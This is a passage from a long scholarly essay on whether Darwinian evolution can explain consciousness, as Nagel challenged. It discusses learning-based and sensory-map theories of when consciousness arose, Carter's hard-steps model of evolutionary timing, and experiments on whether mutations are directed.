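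The by-product view is also awkward if consciousness never acquired any effects, because people's experiences would then play no part in causing them to talk about their experiences, or in causing Nagel to write *Mind and Cosmos*.

### Nagel's four conditions

On pages 52 and 53 Nagel describes what a Darwinian explanation would probably have to include if consciousness can't be reduced to something physical:

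1. At least in later stages, consciousness itself plays an essential part in causing organisms to survive and reproduce.
2. Organisms somehow pass on the relevant features of consciousness through their genes.
3. At least after a certain point, the genetic variation available to selection is mental and physical at once.
4. Earlier mechanisms created the conditions that made all this possible.

The first three are Darwin's usual requirements, applied to experience. A trait must vary, be heritable and affect reproduction. There is some evidence that pain meets them. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, point out that individuals who can't feel pain don't protect themselves, and usually suffer injuries and die early. Some people are born this way because of mutations in a single gene, SCN9A. However, these mutations also stop the nerves from signalling damage, so we can't tell whether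 the missing feeling or the missing signal causes the harm.

Nagel considers the fourth condition the most significant. Every evolutionary account needs earlier stages, and for consciousness these could be nerve cells and simple reflexes. But Nagel thinks that if experience is not physical, its earlier stages may not have been purely physical either.

If the first condition holds, it partly answers Nagel's demand for an explanation of consciousness as such. Yates takes Nagel's complaint to be that the principles connecting brains with experience play no role in the evolution of brains. But if experience affects survival, those principles help to determine which brains spread. Nagel nearly says this himself (pp. 63–64). He writes that if certain structures necessarily combine visual experience with control of action, they would presumably make their owners fitter, and the mental side would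 help to explain evolution, though not the supply of mutations.

Nagel credits Sharon Street with a more modest option, a law that ties experience to the organisation that selection already favours. He says this might be the account "requiring the smallest alteration" to the usual physical picture of evolution. It would make consciousness unlike the redness of blood, because no unconscious brain could perform the same functions. Nagel doesn't say what kind of organisation this might be, but biologists have made several proposals.

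### Learning without limits

The Israeli biologists Eva Jablonka and Simona Ginsburg think that consciousness evolved along with a demanding kind of learning. They take their method from Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemist who studied the origin of life. Biologists disagree about what life is, but they largely agree on a list of abilities, such as metabolism and reproduction, that are together enough for something to be alive. Gánti looked for a single ability that requires all the others, and chose heredity that can vary without limit.

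In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) list eight abilities that most researchers would consider jointly sufficient for consciousness in a living organism. These include selective attention, combining separate features into one object, judging things as good or bad, and telling one's own movements from outside events. They argue that an animal needs all eight for what they call unlimited associative learning.

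Associative learning is learning that one thing goes with another, as when a dog learns that a bell means food. In unlimited associative learning, an animal can learn about a new combination of features, such as something black and yellow that buzzes. It can link associations in a chain, so that a light signals the bell that signals food. It can also connect a signal with something that happens after the signal has stopped, and quickly revise its judgement when a good thing turns bad.

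Birch and colleagues report that rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish have shown several of these abilities in separate experiments. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn about new combinations of sights and build chains with smells. Nobody had tested any of these animals for the whole set at once. The ability seems to be missing in sea slugs and some kinds of worm, although few species have been studied and pond snails can build simple chains.

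To date this learning, Jablonka and Ginsburg identify the brain structures that support it in living animals and look for them in fossil brains. These structures first appear in vertebrates and arthropods (such as insects and crabs) in the Cambrian, which they date to about 540 to 485 million years ago. The ancestors of octopuses, squid and cuttlefish appear around 250 million years later. This means consciousness evolved two or three times, depending on whether vertebrates and arthropods inherited it from a common ancestor. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, gives their earlier count as at least three.

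An animal that can learn about anything it meets can find new food and recognise new dangers within its own lifetime. Feelings can also change before the body's condition does. A thirsty antelope feels relief many minutes before the water has restored its salt balance, so it can leave a water hole before a predator arrives. But an animal that learns to react to partial signs of danger will have many false alarms.

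Jablonka and Ginsburg also take the appearance of some species as a sign that other animals are conscious. Some stick insects copy crumpled leaves in detail and even rock with them in a breeze. Such a disguise can evolve only if predators notice and eat the less convincing insects, so it is good evidence that the predators can tell fine patterns apart. It shows that they are conscious only if this ability requires experience, and it may not, since a phone camera can pick out faces, presumably without experiencing them.

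Researchers can test the theory's predictions on people. An image that appears briefly and is quickly followed by another can affect someone who reports not having seen it. If Jablonka and Ginsburg are right, people should be able to learn simple associations with such an image, but never the unlimited kind. People with blindsight, who respond to objects in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing, should show the same limits. Unlimited learning about things people didn't consciously see would be strong evidence against the theory.

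### Maps in the brain

The neurologist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt use the senses as their marker of consciousness. Neighbouring points in the eye connect to neighbouring points in the brain, so the brain contains a map of what the eye sees. It also has similar maps of the body for touch. In *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, Feinberg and Mallatt (2013) propose that animals become conscious when such maps pass through several levels of the brain and the higher levels combine different senses. On their account, the animal then experiences the high-level maps as images of the world and of its own body.

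All living vertebrates have these layered maps, so their common ancestor very probably had them too. That would mean conscious vertebrates existed before 520 million years ago. Mammals have their highest maps in the cerebral cortex, while fish and amphibians have theirs in the optic tectum, part of the midbrain. Feinberg and Mallatt think that the lamprey, a jawless fish, is probably the simplest living vertebrate with sensory consciousness. Lancelets, small fish-shaped relatives of the vertebrates, have only tiny eyes that don't form images.

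Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, extend this to arthropods and to octopuses and their relatives. They date life to about 3.7 billion years ago, nervous systems to about 580 million and consciousness to between 560 and 520 million. The animals they count as conscious have elaborate sense organs, memory, attention and a way of marking things as good or bad. They suggest, with a question mark, that a conscious brain needs more than 100,000 nerve cells. They think consciousness was useful because it combined a lot of sensory information into one picture of the world and ranked what mattered in it, which made decisions easier.

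In 2013 Feinberg and Mallatt rejected learning as a marker of consciousness because worms, sea slugs and computers can all learn. They were answering an older version of Ginsburg and Jablonka's theory, which dated consciousness to the first worm-like animals, before the Cambrian. Ginsburg and Jablonka have since decided that simple associative learning doesn't require experience, and have moved their date forward into the Cambrian. The two theories now give similar dates, but the date depends on which ability researchers take as the sign of consciousness.

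### Other dates, and no date at all

Researchers disagree about when consciousness first appeared. *Gut consciousness* (2026) reports that those who have worked out the question in detail agree on the Cambrian, though their criteria differ, and that no detailed account puts the origin earlier. But *Scaling up from sentience* (2025) finds growing support for a much later origin in vertebrates, among the early amniotes (the group that contains reptiles, birds and mammals), or even among early birds and mammals. The first amniotes lived about 350 to 330 million years ago. If consciousness in vertebrates began that late, fish and frogs are probably not conscious.

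The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey would restrict feeling to some birds and mammals. As Jablonka and Ginsburg describe his view, unlimited learning may show that an animal uses information intelligently, but not that it feels anything. He looks for signs such as imaginative play and an understanding of what others feel and believe. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that unlimited learning already requires the sense of self his theory relies on.

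Others place the boundary much lower. *Illuminating consciousness* (2026) cites studies of biased judgement in honeybees, delayed gratification in cephalopods, and mirror self-recognition in fish, and even considers a role for consciousness in single-celled organisms. The cephalopod result is impressive because the animal has to hold back from food it could have now to get better food later. But all these studies measure behaviour, so the same doubt applies to them as to the stick insects' predators.

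There may not have been a first conscious animal. Godfrey-Smith argues in *Metazoa* (2020) that experience arose gradually as nervous systems and behaviour grew more complex. *Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* (2020) defends a similar view, arguing that consciousness is unlikely to have appeared suddenly because brains, brain chemistry and behaviour all change without sudden breaks. This is plausible but not conclusive, since gradual changes can have a sudden effect, as when slowly cooling water freezes.

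Natural selection could more easily have favoured consciousness that arose gradually. If a faint sense of discomfort is a little better than none, and a clearer one is better still, consciousness could have improved in small useful steps, as the eye did. If it appeared only once all eight abilities on Birch and colleagues' list were in place, selection could not have favoured it before then. But this wouldn't necessarily have caused a long delay, because attention, memory and the other abilities are useful separately and could have evolved for that reason.

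### Whether these theories explain experience

Both of the main biological theories explain well why learning and sensory maps helped animals, and they give reasonable evidence of when these abilities appeared. To explain consciousness too, they need the constitutive claim that a living animal with these abilities is conscious, which biologists can't establish from fossils.

Birch and colleagues support it by citing agreement among researchers, which they acknowledge is incomplete. Some theorists hold that a mental state is conscious only if the animal also represents that state to itself, so an animal could have all eight abilities and experience nothing. *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks* (2025) also concerns awareness of one's own mental states, and argues that this awareness may have had different functions in different species. *How to Live in the Moment*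 (2025) argues that evolutionary reasoning can suggest what consciousness is for, but that researchers must test these suggestions mainly through experiments on people and other living animals.

Jablonka and Ginsburg admit that there is some gap between experience itself and their description of behaviour and brains, but say that an animal with the abilities they describe is "as close as we can get" to a biological account of minimal consciousness. Feinberg and Mallatt go further, comparing consciousness to other properties that appear when many parts interact and concluding that science faces no special gap here. They say the only remaining difference is between having an experience and observing someone else's brain.

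Godfrey-Smith makes a similar point in the London Review of Books. If materialism were true, he writes, it would still seem false, because having an experience is very different from describing one, whatever we are made of. This weakens the argument that experience can't be physical because it doesn't seem physical. But it doesn't explain why a layered map of the body should hurt when something damages the body, so Nagel's complaint still stands on that question.

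But he can't infer from this that there was too little time. If a law connects experience with this sort of learning or mapping, then Street's option is correct, and experience appeared as soon as the ability did, even if nobody ever explains the law.

### From the first nerves to the first experience

The table compares the proposed dates with two approximate dates for the first nervous systems, one from each of the molecular clock studies described earlier.

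| Proposal | First conscious animals (million years ago) | Time since nerves, if they appeared 580 million years ago | Time since nerves, if they appeared 725 million years ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Mallatt | 560–520 | 20–60 million years | 165–205 million years |
| Jablonka and Ginsburg | 540–485 | 40–95 million years | 185–240 million years |
| Early amniotes, as in *Scaling up from sentience* | 350–330 | 230–250 million years | 375–395 million years |

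The shortest interval is 20 million years. At 4,100 years for each useful mutation, that is long enough for nearly 4,900, even if they spread one at a time. But it is too short for three particular mutations that are useful only together, which take about 50 million years in the same population, and far too short for drift to fix even one particular useless mutation. Both would fit into the interval before the early amniotes if populations stayed as large.

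## Whether the history of life shows that its main steps were improbable

An estimate based on mutation rates needs a particular target, and nobody can list the mutations that led from the first cells to animals with nerves. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, the astrophysicist Brandon Carter (1983) tried to judge how improbable the main steps of evolution were, using only their dates.

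Carter compared the 4 to 5 billion years between the Earth's formation and the first scientific civilisation with the roughly 10 billion years for which the Sun can burn hydrogen steadily. He saw no reason why the two times should be within a factor of about two of each other, because the pace of evolution depends on mutation and selection, while the Sun's lifetime depends on gravity and nuclear reactions.

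Carter then asked how long observers would take to evolve, on average, if a planet stayed habitable forever. By observers he meant creatures able to do science, not merely conscious ones. If the average were a few million years, we should have appeared when the Sun was young. If it were about 10 billion years, its closeness to the Sun's lifetime would be an unexplained coincidence. If it were far longer than the Sun's lifetime, most planets would become uninhabitable before observers evolved, and on the rare planets where observers did evolve, they would usually appear late. Carter thought this last possibility best explained what we see.

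### The mathematics of hard steps

Carter supposed that evolution must complete a few steps that are each expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Later writers call these hard steps. Easy steps, such as the evolution of eyes, happen soon enough to ignore.

Let T be the habitable period and λ₁, λ₂, … λₙ the chances per year of the n hard steps, which have to happen in order. Each step is so unlikely that a planet still waiting after a billion years is in almost the same position as one that has just started. All sets of dates in the right order are therefore about equally likely. It is as if someone dropped n pins at random on a ruler of length T and numbered them from left to right. The chance that they all land within the first t years grows as tⁿ, and only one of their n! possible orders is the right one. The chance of finishing by time t is therefore

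P(t) ≈ λ₁λ₂…λₙ × tⁿ/n!.

With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 16 times as likely to complete them all. Cancer follows a similar rule because it typically takes six or seven hard mutations, according to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). If it takes six mutations and their rates stay constant, a person is 64 times as likely to have developed cancer by age 80 as by age 40.

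Now consider only the planets that succeed. The chance that the last step had happened by time t is (t/T)ⁿ, so its average date is nT/(n + 1), and the expected time left is

T/(n + 1).

The pins also mark the dates of the earlier steps. They divide the ruler into n + 1 pieces with the same average length, so the average time between steps is also T/(n + 1).

The λs have cancelled out. Suppose T is 5.3 billion years and there are four hard steps, each with an expected wait of 100 billion years. About one planet in 3 million will succeed. If each expected wait is a trillion years instead, only about one in 30 billion will. On the planets that succeed, the steps happen at the same average times in both cases. Even on one planet, a step with an expected wait of 100 billion years takes as long on average as one with an expected wait of 100 trillion, if both happen in time. We therefore can't tell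 how hard the steps were from when they happened on Earth. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) calls such timing "a selection effect, not a rate measurement".

A step that has only one chance to happen on each planet doesn't affect the dates of the other steps. If only one planet in a million forms with the right minerals for oxygen to build up, conscious creatures will appear on a million times fewer planets, but the histories of those planets will look the same.

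### How many hard steps there were

The dates are slightly more useful for counting the steps. In 1983 Carter took T to be the Sun's lifetime of 10 billion years. About half of that is left, which fits n = 1. He concluded that there had been one or two hard steps, perhaps the origin of the genetic code and a late breakthrough in the evolution of the brain.

The Sun is getting brighter, however, and will make the Earth uninhabitable long before it runs out of hydrogen. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, expect this in about 1 billion years, give or take half a billion. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, date the first oceans to between 4.4 and 4.2 billion years ago. If the habitable period began 4.3 billion years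 ago and has 1 billion left, T is 5.3 billion years, and

5.3/(n + 1) = 1, so n ≈ 4.

If only half a billion years are left, n is between 8 and 9. If 1.5 billion are left, it is about 3.

These are only best fits. With 1 billion years left, any number of hard steps from 2 to 10 makes the date of our arrival at least two-thirds as likely as the best-fitting number does, and a single step makes it nearly half as likely.

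In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) looked to the fossil record for more evidence and proposed six steps: life (perhaps on Mars), photosynthesising bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, animals and humans. Mills and colleagues take the five most popular candidates from several such lists. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart, and the longest gap is only two or three times the shortest.

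These steps are more evenly spaced than Carter's model would lead us to expect, so their spacing supports the model less than it seems to. Pins dropped at random leave gaps that vary a lot in size, and four such gaps will all be within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten. Some researchers have also used even spacing to choose candidate steps, which could explain why the popular candidates are evenly spaced.

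### An estimate of the odds

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard the steps were while assuming almost nothing about them in advance. They let the expected wait for each step be anything between the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10¹⁹ years, with every power of ten equally likely. They then calculated how well each combination of waits fitted the actual dates, and divided the result by that combination's chance of completing all the steps before the Earth became uninhabitable. They divided by this chance because observers can date the steps only on planets where all of them happened in time.

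One version used four steps: life 3.8 billion years ago, cells with nuclei 1.8 billion, sex 1.2 billion, and intelligence near the present. The table gives the probability that the chance of completing all four in time exceeds a certain level.

| Chance of completing all four steps | Probability before using the dates | Probability after using them |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100 | 18% | 0.03% |
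| Above 1 in 10¹² | 39% | 1.4% |
| Above 1 in 10²⁴ | 71% | 11% |

The observable universe has roughly 10²⁴ stars, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that we may be the only intelligent civilisation in it.

This result depends heavily on the range of expected waits allowed. The dates count strongly against short waits, since a step that took a billion years probably didn't have an expected wait of less than 100 million. But they fit an expected wait of 100 billion years and one of 10¹⁹ years equally well. The remaining range, from 100 million to 10¹⁹ years, covers about 11 powers of ten, and only the lowest two are below 10 billion years, so most steps will come out as hard. If the longest wait allowed had been 10 billion years, half of the probability would have been on waits that give a planet more than a 1 per cent chance of success.

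Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report this themselves, but think such a low limit is unrealistic because some steps may have needed a very rare combination of accidents. That possibility is a good reason to take very long waits seriously, but it isn't evidence that the waits were that long.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that our existence is no evidence of how common observers are. Some philosophers hold that we should expect to find ourselves in a universe with many observers. If they are right, the calculation favours quick steps instead. But their view would also make us almost certain that the universe is enormous or infinite, without any astronomical evidence.

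*Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes another objection, by Whitmire, who says that we should judge the evidence as if life had not yet begun. The Earth was then one of many similar planets, so the appearance of life here suggests that life starts easily. But nobody picked the Earth in advance. If life had begun on a different planet, its inhabitants would now be making the same argument about their own planet.

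Finding that a step happened twice independently would be much better evidence of how hard it was. Multicellular life arose more than 40 times, so it can't have been very hard. Red dwarf stars provide another test. They last about a trillion years, which is 200 times as long as a habitable period of 5 billion years. If observers require four hard steps, planets around red dwarfs should be about 1.6 billion (200⁴) times as likely to produce them. Since we orbit a different kind of star, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues predict that planets around red dwarfs are unfit for complex life.

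### Waiting for oxygen

In 1983 Carter wrote that it was hard to think why our arrival should have been greatly delayed if evolution was quick. Mills and colleagues suggest that we could not have appeared until the environment was suitable, and above all until there was enough oxygen.

The air had less than a hundred-thousandth of its present oxygen until some time between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Animals probably need at least 0.1 to 1 per cent of the present level, though this is uncertain. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need between 53 and 59 per cent. The air did not reach that level and stay there until 420 to 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 per cent of its history.

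Mills and colleagues also question whether steps that seem to have happened only once were improbable. Some may have happened more than once without leaving evidence. Well over a billion years ago, an ancestor of algae and plants took in a photosynthesising bacterium, which became a permanent part of its cells. Biologists long thought that this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* did much the same about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know about them. In other cases, the first organisms to take a step may have prevented others from taking it later. Early oxygen-producing bacteria, for example, could have crowded out any later rivals.

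In *The Cosmic Zoo* (2017), Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains argue that once life exists, evolution can reach most of the major innovations readily, often by several routes, so complex animals should be common wherever life has started and conditions stay good for long enough. Repeated evolution is stronger evidence for this than the dates when innovations appeared, and it is good evidence that eyes and multicellular bodies evolve readily. The case for cells with nuclei is weaker, because every known example descends from one ancestor.

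Carter (2007) replied to the argument about oxygen that living things had produced it through photosynthesis, and that later organisms had helped it build up by burying carbon that would otherwise have used it up. A hard step might therefore have caused the delay. Mills and colleagues accept that their alternative works only if the rise in oxygen was itself likely, and they don't claim to have refuted Carter.

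Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two ideas. He thinks that oxygen-producing photosynthesis and cells with nuclei were probably hard steps, and that each led to slow changes in the environment that had to run their course before the next step could happen. Suppose these delays add up to Δ. The pins then have only T − Δ of the ruler to land on, and the expected time left is

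(T − Δ)/(n + 1).

The table shows how much the answer depends on the delay.

| Assumptions | Habitable period | Delay | Time left | Best value of n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter in 1983 | 10 billion years | none | 5 billion | 1 |
| Watson, without delays | 5.7 billion | none | 1.14 billion | 4 |
| Watson, with delays | 5.7 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.14 billion | 2.7 |
| Humans possible only in the last 400 million years | 5.3 billion | 3.9 billion | 1 billion | 0.4 |

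In the last row, the whole wait for breathable air is a predictable result of geology and chemistry, so no hard steps are needed. The dates therefore fit anything from no hard steps to several, depending on how much of the wait we attribute to the environment.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) presents the account by Mills and colleagues as an alternative to the hard steps. The dispute remains open, but telescopes may help to settle it. If Mills and colleagues are right, many older Earth-like planets should have plenty of oxygen in their air. Watson thinks we will almost certainly find none. Because oxygen can also build up without life, he advises looking for methane alongside it. The two gases destroy each other unless something keeps replacing them.

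### Many planets and Nagel's objection

Suppose that Carter is right, and observers typically take far longer to evolve than the Earth has existed. Time would then be short on any one planet, but as we have already seen, observers could still be almost certain to evolve somewhere. If evolution requires four steps that each take 100 billion years on average, one planet in 3 million succeeds. If one star in a million has a suitable planet, the observable universe contains about 10¹⁸ suitable planets, and about 300 billion of them will produce observers. All of those observers will find that evolution on their planet was much quicker than expected.

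If the chance per planet is far below 1 in 10²⁴, the observable universe is too small for this reply to work, and we would have to suppose that there is much more beyond it. The extra planets must also provide more chances for whatever is rare to occur, as *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues. More planets mean more chances of a rare mutation, but they don't help if the laws of nature make consciousness impossible.

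Nagel objects (p. 95, note 9) that we don't explain something by pointing out that we wouldn't exist without it. If a passenger asks why the air pressure in a jet is close to that at sea level, saying that the passenger would otherwise be dead doesn't answer the question. He also thinks that to say all possible universes exist is to give up on explaining anything.

He is right that the jet's cabin pressure has a cause other than the passenger's survival. But the reply from many planets does offer a cause, which is ordinary evolution with a very large number of attempts. We can infer from our existence only that we are looking back on a successful one. If ten million jets flew with cabin pressures set at random, a few would have breathable air, and the surviving passengers would be wrong to infer that someone had set theirs on purpose. Other universes are speculative, but astronomers have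 found thousands of planets around other stars.

Carter used the point more modestly. He imagined someone who sets a trap to find out whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn, and catches a mouse. If the trap can catch only mice, this is not evidence that mice rather than rats are eating the wheat. Similarly, we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution had produced observers, so the fact that it did so here is not evidence that this was likely, or that a law made it likely.

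A teleological law might not have shortened our history much. If it made each of four hard steps ten times as likely, conscious creatures would appear on 10,000 times as many planets, but they would take about as long to appear on each. If the law were strong enough to make the steps easy, we should have appeared much earlier, unless the environment delayed us. Carter estimated that evolution took tens of thousands of times longer than it would have if strong selection had always favoured the present outcome. His estimate overstates how fast directed selection could have worked, because it ignores how many of the intermediate forms could not have survived, but it suggests that nothing steadily directed evolution towards us.

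### Intelligence and consciousness

Carter's argument is about creatures that can estimate the age of the Sun, and a fish may be conscious without being able to do that. On most of the proposals in the previous section, consciousness is hundreds of millions of years older than science, so the late arrival of scientists isn't evidence that consciousness came late or was hard to evolve.

If Jablonka and Ginsburg are right that consciousness evolved two or three times, it was probably not a hard step for animals that already had nervous systems. A step that takes 100 billion years on average has only about a 0.5 per cent chance of happening again within 500 million years of the first time. Earlier steps that all these animals share, such as the origin of cells with nuclei, could still have been very hard.

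Human intelligence may be a different case. Watson counts it as a hard step because he sees no basic reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years. Mills and colleagues are less sure, because crows and octopuses use tools, and modern humans may have driven other intelligent species, such as the Neanderthals, to extinction. If Watson is right and the expected wait was 100 billion years, only about one planet in 70 would get from animals to scientists in the 1.4 billion years that land animals have on Earth, from the arrival of breathable air to the end of the habitable period. The other 69 might have conscious animals for all that time but no scientists.

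## Whether mutations are directed towards useful outcomes

We can't tell from the dates of past events whether anything favoured them, but mutations are still happening and biologists can count them. Asa Gray thought that God led variation along useful lines, and Nagel suspects that a law of nature does. If either is right, mutations should show some bias towards useful outcomes.

People often confuse three claims about such a bias. The first, which geneticists accept, is that some mutations are more frequent than others. The second is that bodies develop in a way that makes an undirected mutation more likely to be useful. Neither is teleological, because teleology requires the third claim, that mutations happen because of what they will lead to.

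### Resistance to a virus

When a bacteriologist adds a virus to a culture of bacteria, nearly all the bacteria die, but the descendants of the few survivors are resistant. In the early 1940s, some biologists thought that the virus caused the resistance. Others thought that a few bacteria had already mutated and the virus only killed the rest. *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance* (Luria and Delbrück, 1943) introduced what is now called the fluctuation test to decide between these explanations.

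If the virus causes resistance, each bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant when the virus arrives. The number of resistant bacteria should then follow a Poisson distribution across similar cultures, so its variance should be about equal to its mean.

If the mutations happen earlier, while the culture is growing, their timing matters a great deal. Suppose that the culture ends with N bacteria and that each has a chance u of mutating per division. About uN/2ʲ mutations happen j divisions before the end, and each leaves 2ʲ resistant descendants. On average, the mutations from that generation contribute

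(uN/2ʲ) × 2ʲ = uN

resistant bacteria, which is the same for every generation. But they contribute

(uN/2ʲ) × (2ʲ)² = uN × 2ʲ

to the variance, and this doubles with each division further back. Most cultures have no early mutation and end up with few resistant bacteria, while an occasional culture has one and ends up with hundreds. Luria and Delbrück compared this to a slot machine, which usually pays little and very rarely pays a jackpot.

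Luria started each culture with only 50 to 500 bacteria to make it very unlikely that any were already resistant. To check the counting method, he also took ten samples from a single culture.

| Source of the samples | Average number of resistant colonies | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One culture, ten samples | 16.7 | 15 |
| Nine separate cultures | 26.8 | 1,217 |
| Ten separate cultures | 62 | 3,498 |
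| Twelve separate cultures | 30 | 6,620 |

Five of the twelve cultures in the last row had no resistant colonies, and one had 303. In a larger experiment with 87 cultures the average was 28.6, but 29 cultures had none. If the virus had caused the resistance, the chance of any one culture having none would have been e^(−28.6), or about 1 in 2.6 trillion.

Lederberg and Lederberg (1952), in *Replica Plating and Indirect Selection of Bacterial Mutants*, bred resistant bacteria that had never been exposed to the virus. They grew a film of bacteria on a plain plate, pressed a piece of velveteen onto it, and used the cloth to print the same pattern onto several plates coated with virus. At least half of the resistant colonies, and often nearly all, came up in the same places on each plate, so the bacteria in those places on the original plate must already have been resistant.

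The Lederbergs then took bacteria from one of these places on the plain plate, grew them and repeated the process. Each round made resistant bacteria about 100 times more common, and after about four rounds they had pure resistant lines. About 100 generations later, all 1,333 colonies they tested were still resistant. The method also worked for resistance to the antibiotic streptomycin.

These experiments show that bacteria don't need to be exposed to a virus to become resistant to it. They are weaker evidence that a threat never causes useful mutations, because this virus kills sensitive bacteria too quickly for them to respond. Luria and Delbrück left open whether their result applied generally.

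One exception is CRISPR, a defence in some bacteria that stores pieces of an attacking virus's DNA in the bacterium's own DNA, which also protects its descendants. Explore Biology's *Mutations relentless drivers of evolution and disease* calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the idea that organisms pass on what they acquire during life. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, note that Luria and Delbrück's results might have been harder to interpret with a different strain, given the bacterial defences discovered since. But CRISPR depends on specialised proteins that selection has shaped, and it responds to a virus that is already there.

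### Starving bacteria

In 1988 John Cairns, Julie Overbaugh and Stephan Miller tested bacteria with starvation instead of a virus, which gave them time to respond. They spread *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only food. Mutants that could digest it kept appearing for days, although the bacteria were hardly growing, and these mutants did not seem to build up when lactose was missing. Cairns and his colleagues suggested that "bacteria can choose which mutations they should produce". *The importance of genes does not predict their mutation rate* (Radrizzani and Hurst, 2026) quotes this as an example of how dramatically people have presented claims of non-random mutation.

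Later researchers found two explanations that don't require bacteria to choose their mutations. One is that starvation seems to raise the mutation rate in general, making both useful and harmful mutations more common. Patricia Foster and others showed that starving bacteria also acquired mutations that did nothing to help them digest lactose.

John Roth and his colleagues argued that some of the bacteria were in fact growing. In the strain researchers studied most, the defective gene still worked a little, so a cell that happened to have extra copies could digest some lactose and grow slowly, and descendants with even more copies grew faster. A tiny colony of 10,000 cells with 50 copies each has 500,000 copies in which the right mutation could occur, compared with one in a single normal cell. On this account, what looked like directed mutation was ordinary selection for extra copies. The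 two explanations are compatible, and biologists have argued for years about how much each contributes.

*Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* supports an explanation like Roth's in another bacterium. Starving populations again produced mutants that could use the available food. The researchers used both older methods, replica plating and the fluctuation test, and found that the mutants descended from rare cells with gene duplications that had arisen before starvation began.

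### Whether important genes mutate less

Mutation rates vary widely along the DNA for reasons unrelated to usefulness. A letter's neighbours affect how easily it mutates, and Radrizzani and Hurst found a roughly tenfold difference between the most and least mutable three-letter combinations in *E. coli*. *Non-adaptive evolutionary forces predominantly shape nucleotide composition near human transcription start sites* (Palazzo, 2026) reports a sharp peak in mutation at the points where human cells start copying genes into RNA. The peak depends on how active this copying is in the testes.

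Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) made a stronger claim about thale cress, a small flowering plant, in *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*. They reported that mutations were half as frequent inside genes as around them, and two-thirds less frequent in essential genes, which the plant needs to survive. They linked this pattern to chemical marks on the DNA and its packaging, and thought the pattern challenged the view of mutation as "a directionless force in evolution".

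The main objection is that many of these mutations may not have been real. *Re-evaluating evidence for adaptive mutation rate variation* (Wang, Ho and colleagues, 2023) found many sequencing and analysis errors in the data, and the main trends did not hold in the higher-quality part. Monroe and colleagues also argued from the variation in wild plants, but *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana* (Charlesworth and Jensen, 2022) showed that selection could produce the same pattern by removing harmful mutations after they occur. According to the review *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, Monroe and colleagues maintain that their findings hold despite the errors.

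Radrizzani and Hurst point out that the higher-quality data contained too few mutations for a strong test. They ran a larger test on *E. coli* and yeast, using mutations from laboratory lines in which selection had had little chance to act. They compared the *E. coli* set, which had more than 3,500 mutations, with 10,000 simulations that accounted for each mutation's neighbouring DNA letters. Essential genes differed from other genes by only about 3.5 per cent, which was not statistically significant, and genes for abundant proteins were not protected either. These results make it unlikely that important genes are protected from mutation as a general rule, though they don't settle what happens in thale cress.

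Even if Monroe and colleagues are right, their finding would not make up for a shortage of useful mutations. Protecting a gene from mutation prevents useful changes as well as harmful ones, so if the mutation rate in that gene halves, the wait for any particular improvement to it doubles.

Natural selection could produce such protection without any goal. A repair system that works best on active genes prevents damage in thousands of genes at once, so organisms that have it leave more offspring. Radrizzani and Hurst note that selection to protect only a few particular genes would be much weaker.

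### Sickle cells and sleeping sickness

The Israeli biologist Adi Livnat and his colleagues have the most interesting recent evidence for a link between mutation and usefulness. They study individual mutations known to be useful in one part of the world, such as the sickle-cell mutation in the haemoglobin gene *HBB*. One copy of this mutation protects against malaria, but two cause sickle-cell anaemia.

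Melamed, Nov and colleagues (2022), in *De novo mutation rates at the single-mutation resolution in a human HBB*, looked for new cases of this mutation in sperm. They used an enzyme that cuts the normal sequence but not the mutants, which let them detect a single mutant among 100 million copies. They examined seven samples from African donors and four from European donors, and also looked at *HBD*, a related gene that contains the same stretch of DNA but in which the mutation is not thought to protect against malaria.

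The mutation appeared nine times in the African *HBB* samples and nowhere else. That is about 35 times the rate expected from the genome-wide average for this type of change. A single mutation could have been copied as sperm-forming cells divided, like an early mutation in one of Luria's cultures, so the nine cases show only that the mutation arose separately at least three times, once in each of three samples.

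The statistical case for a link with usefulness is fairly weak. Melamed and colleagues compared the seven African *HBB* samples with the other 15 combinations of sample and gene. If the three positive results had fallen at random among all 22, the chance that all three would be African *HBB* samples is

(7 × 6 × 5)/(22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.023,

which is the figure they report. But if we compare Africans with Europeans for *HBB* alone, the chance is (7 × 6 × 5)/(11 × 10 × 9), or about 21 per cent. The result is good evidence that this mutation is unusually frequent, but not that it is more frequent in Africans.

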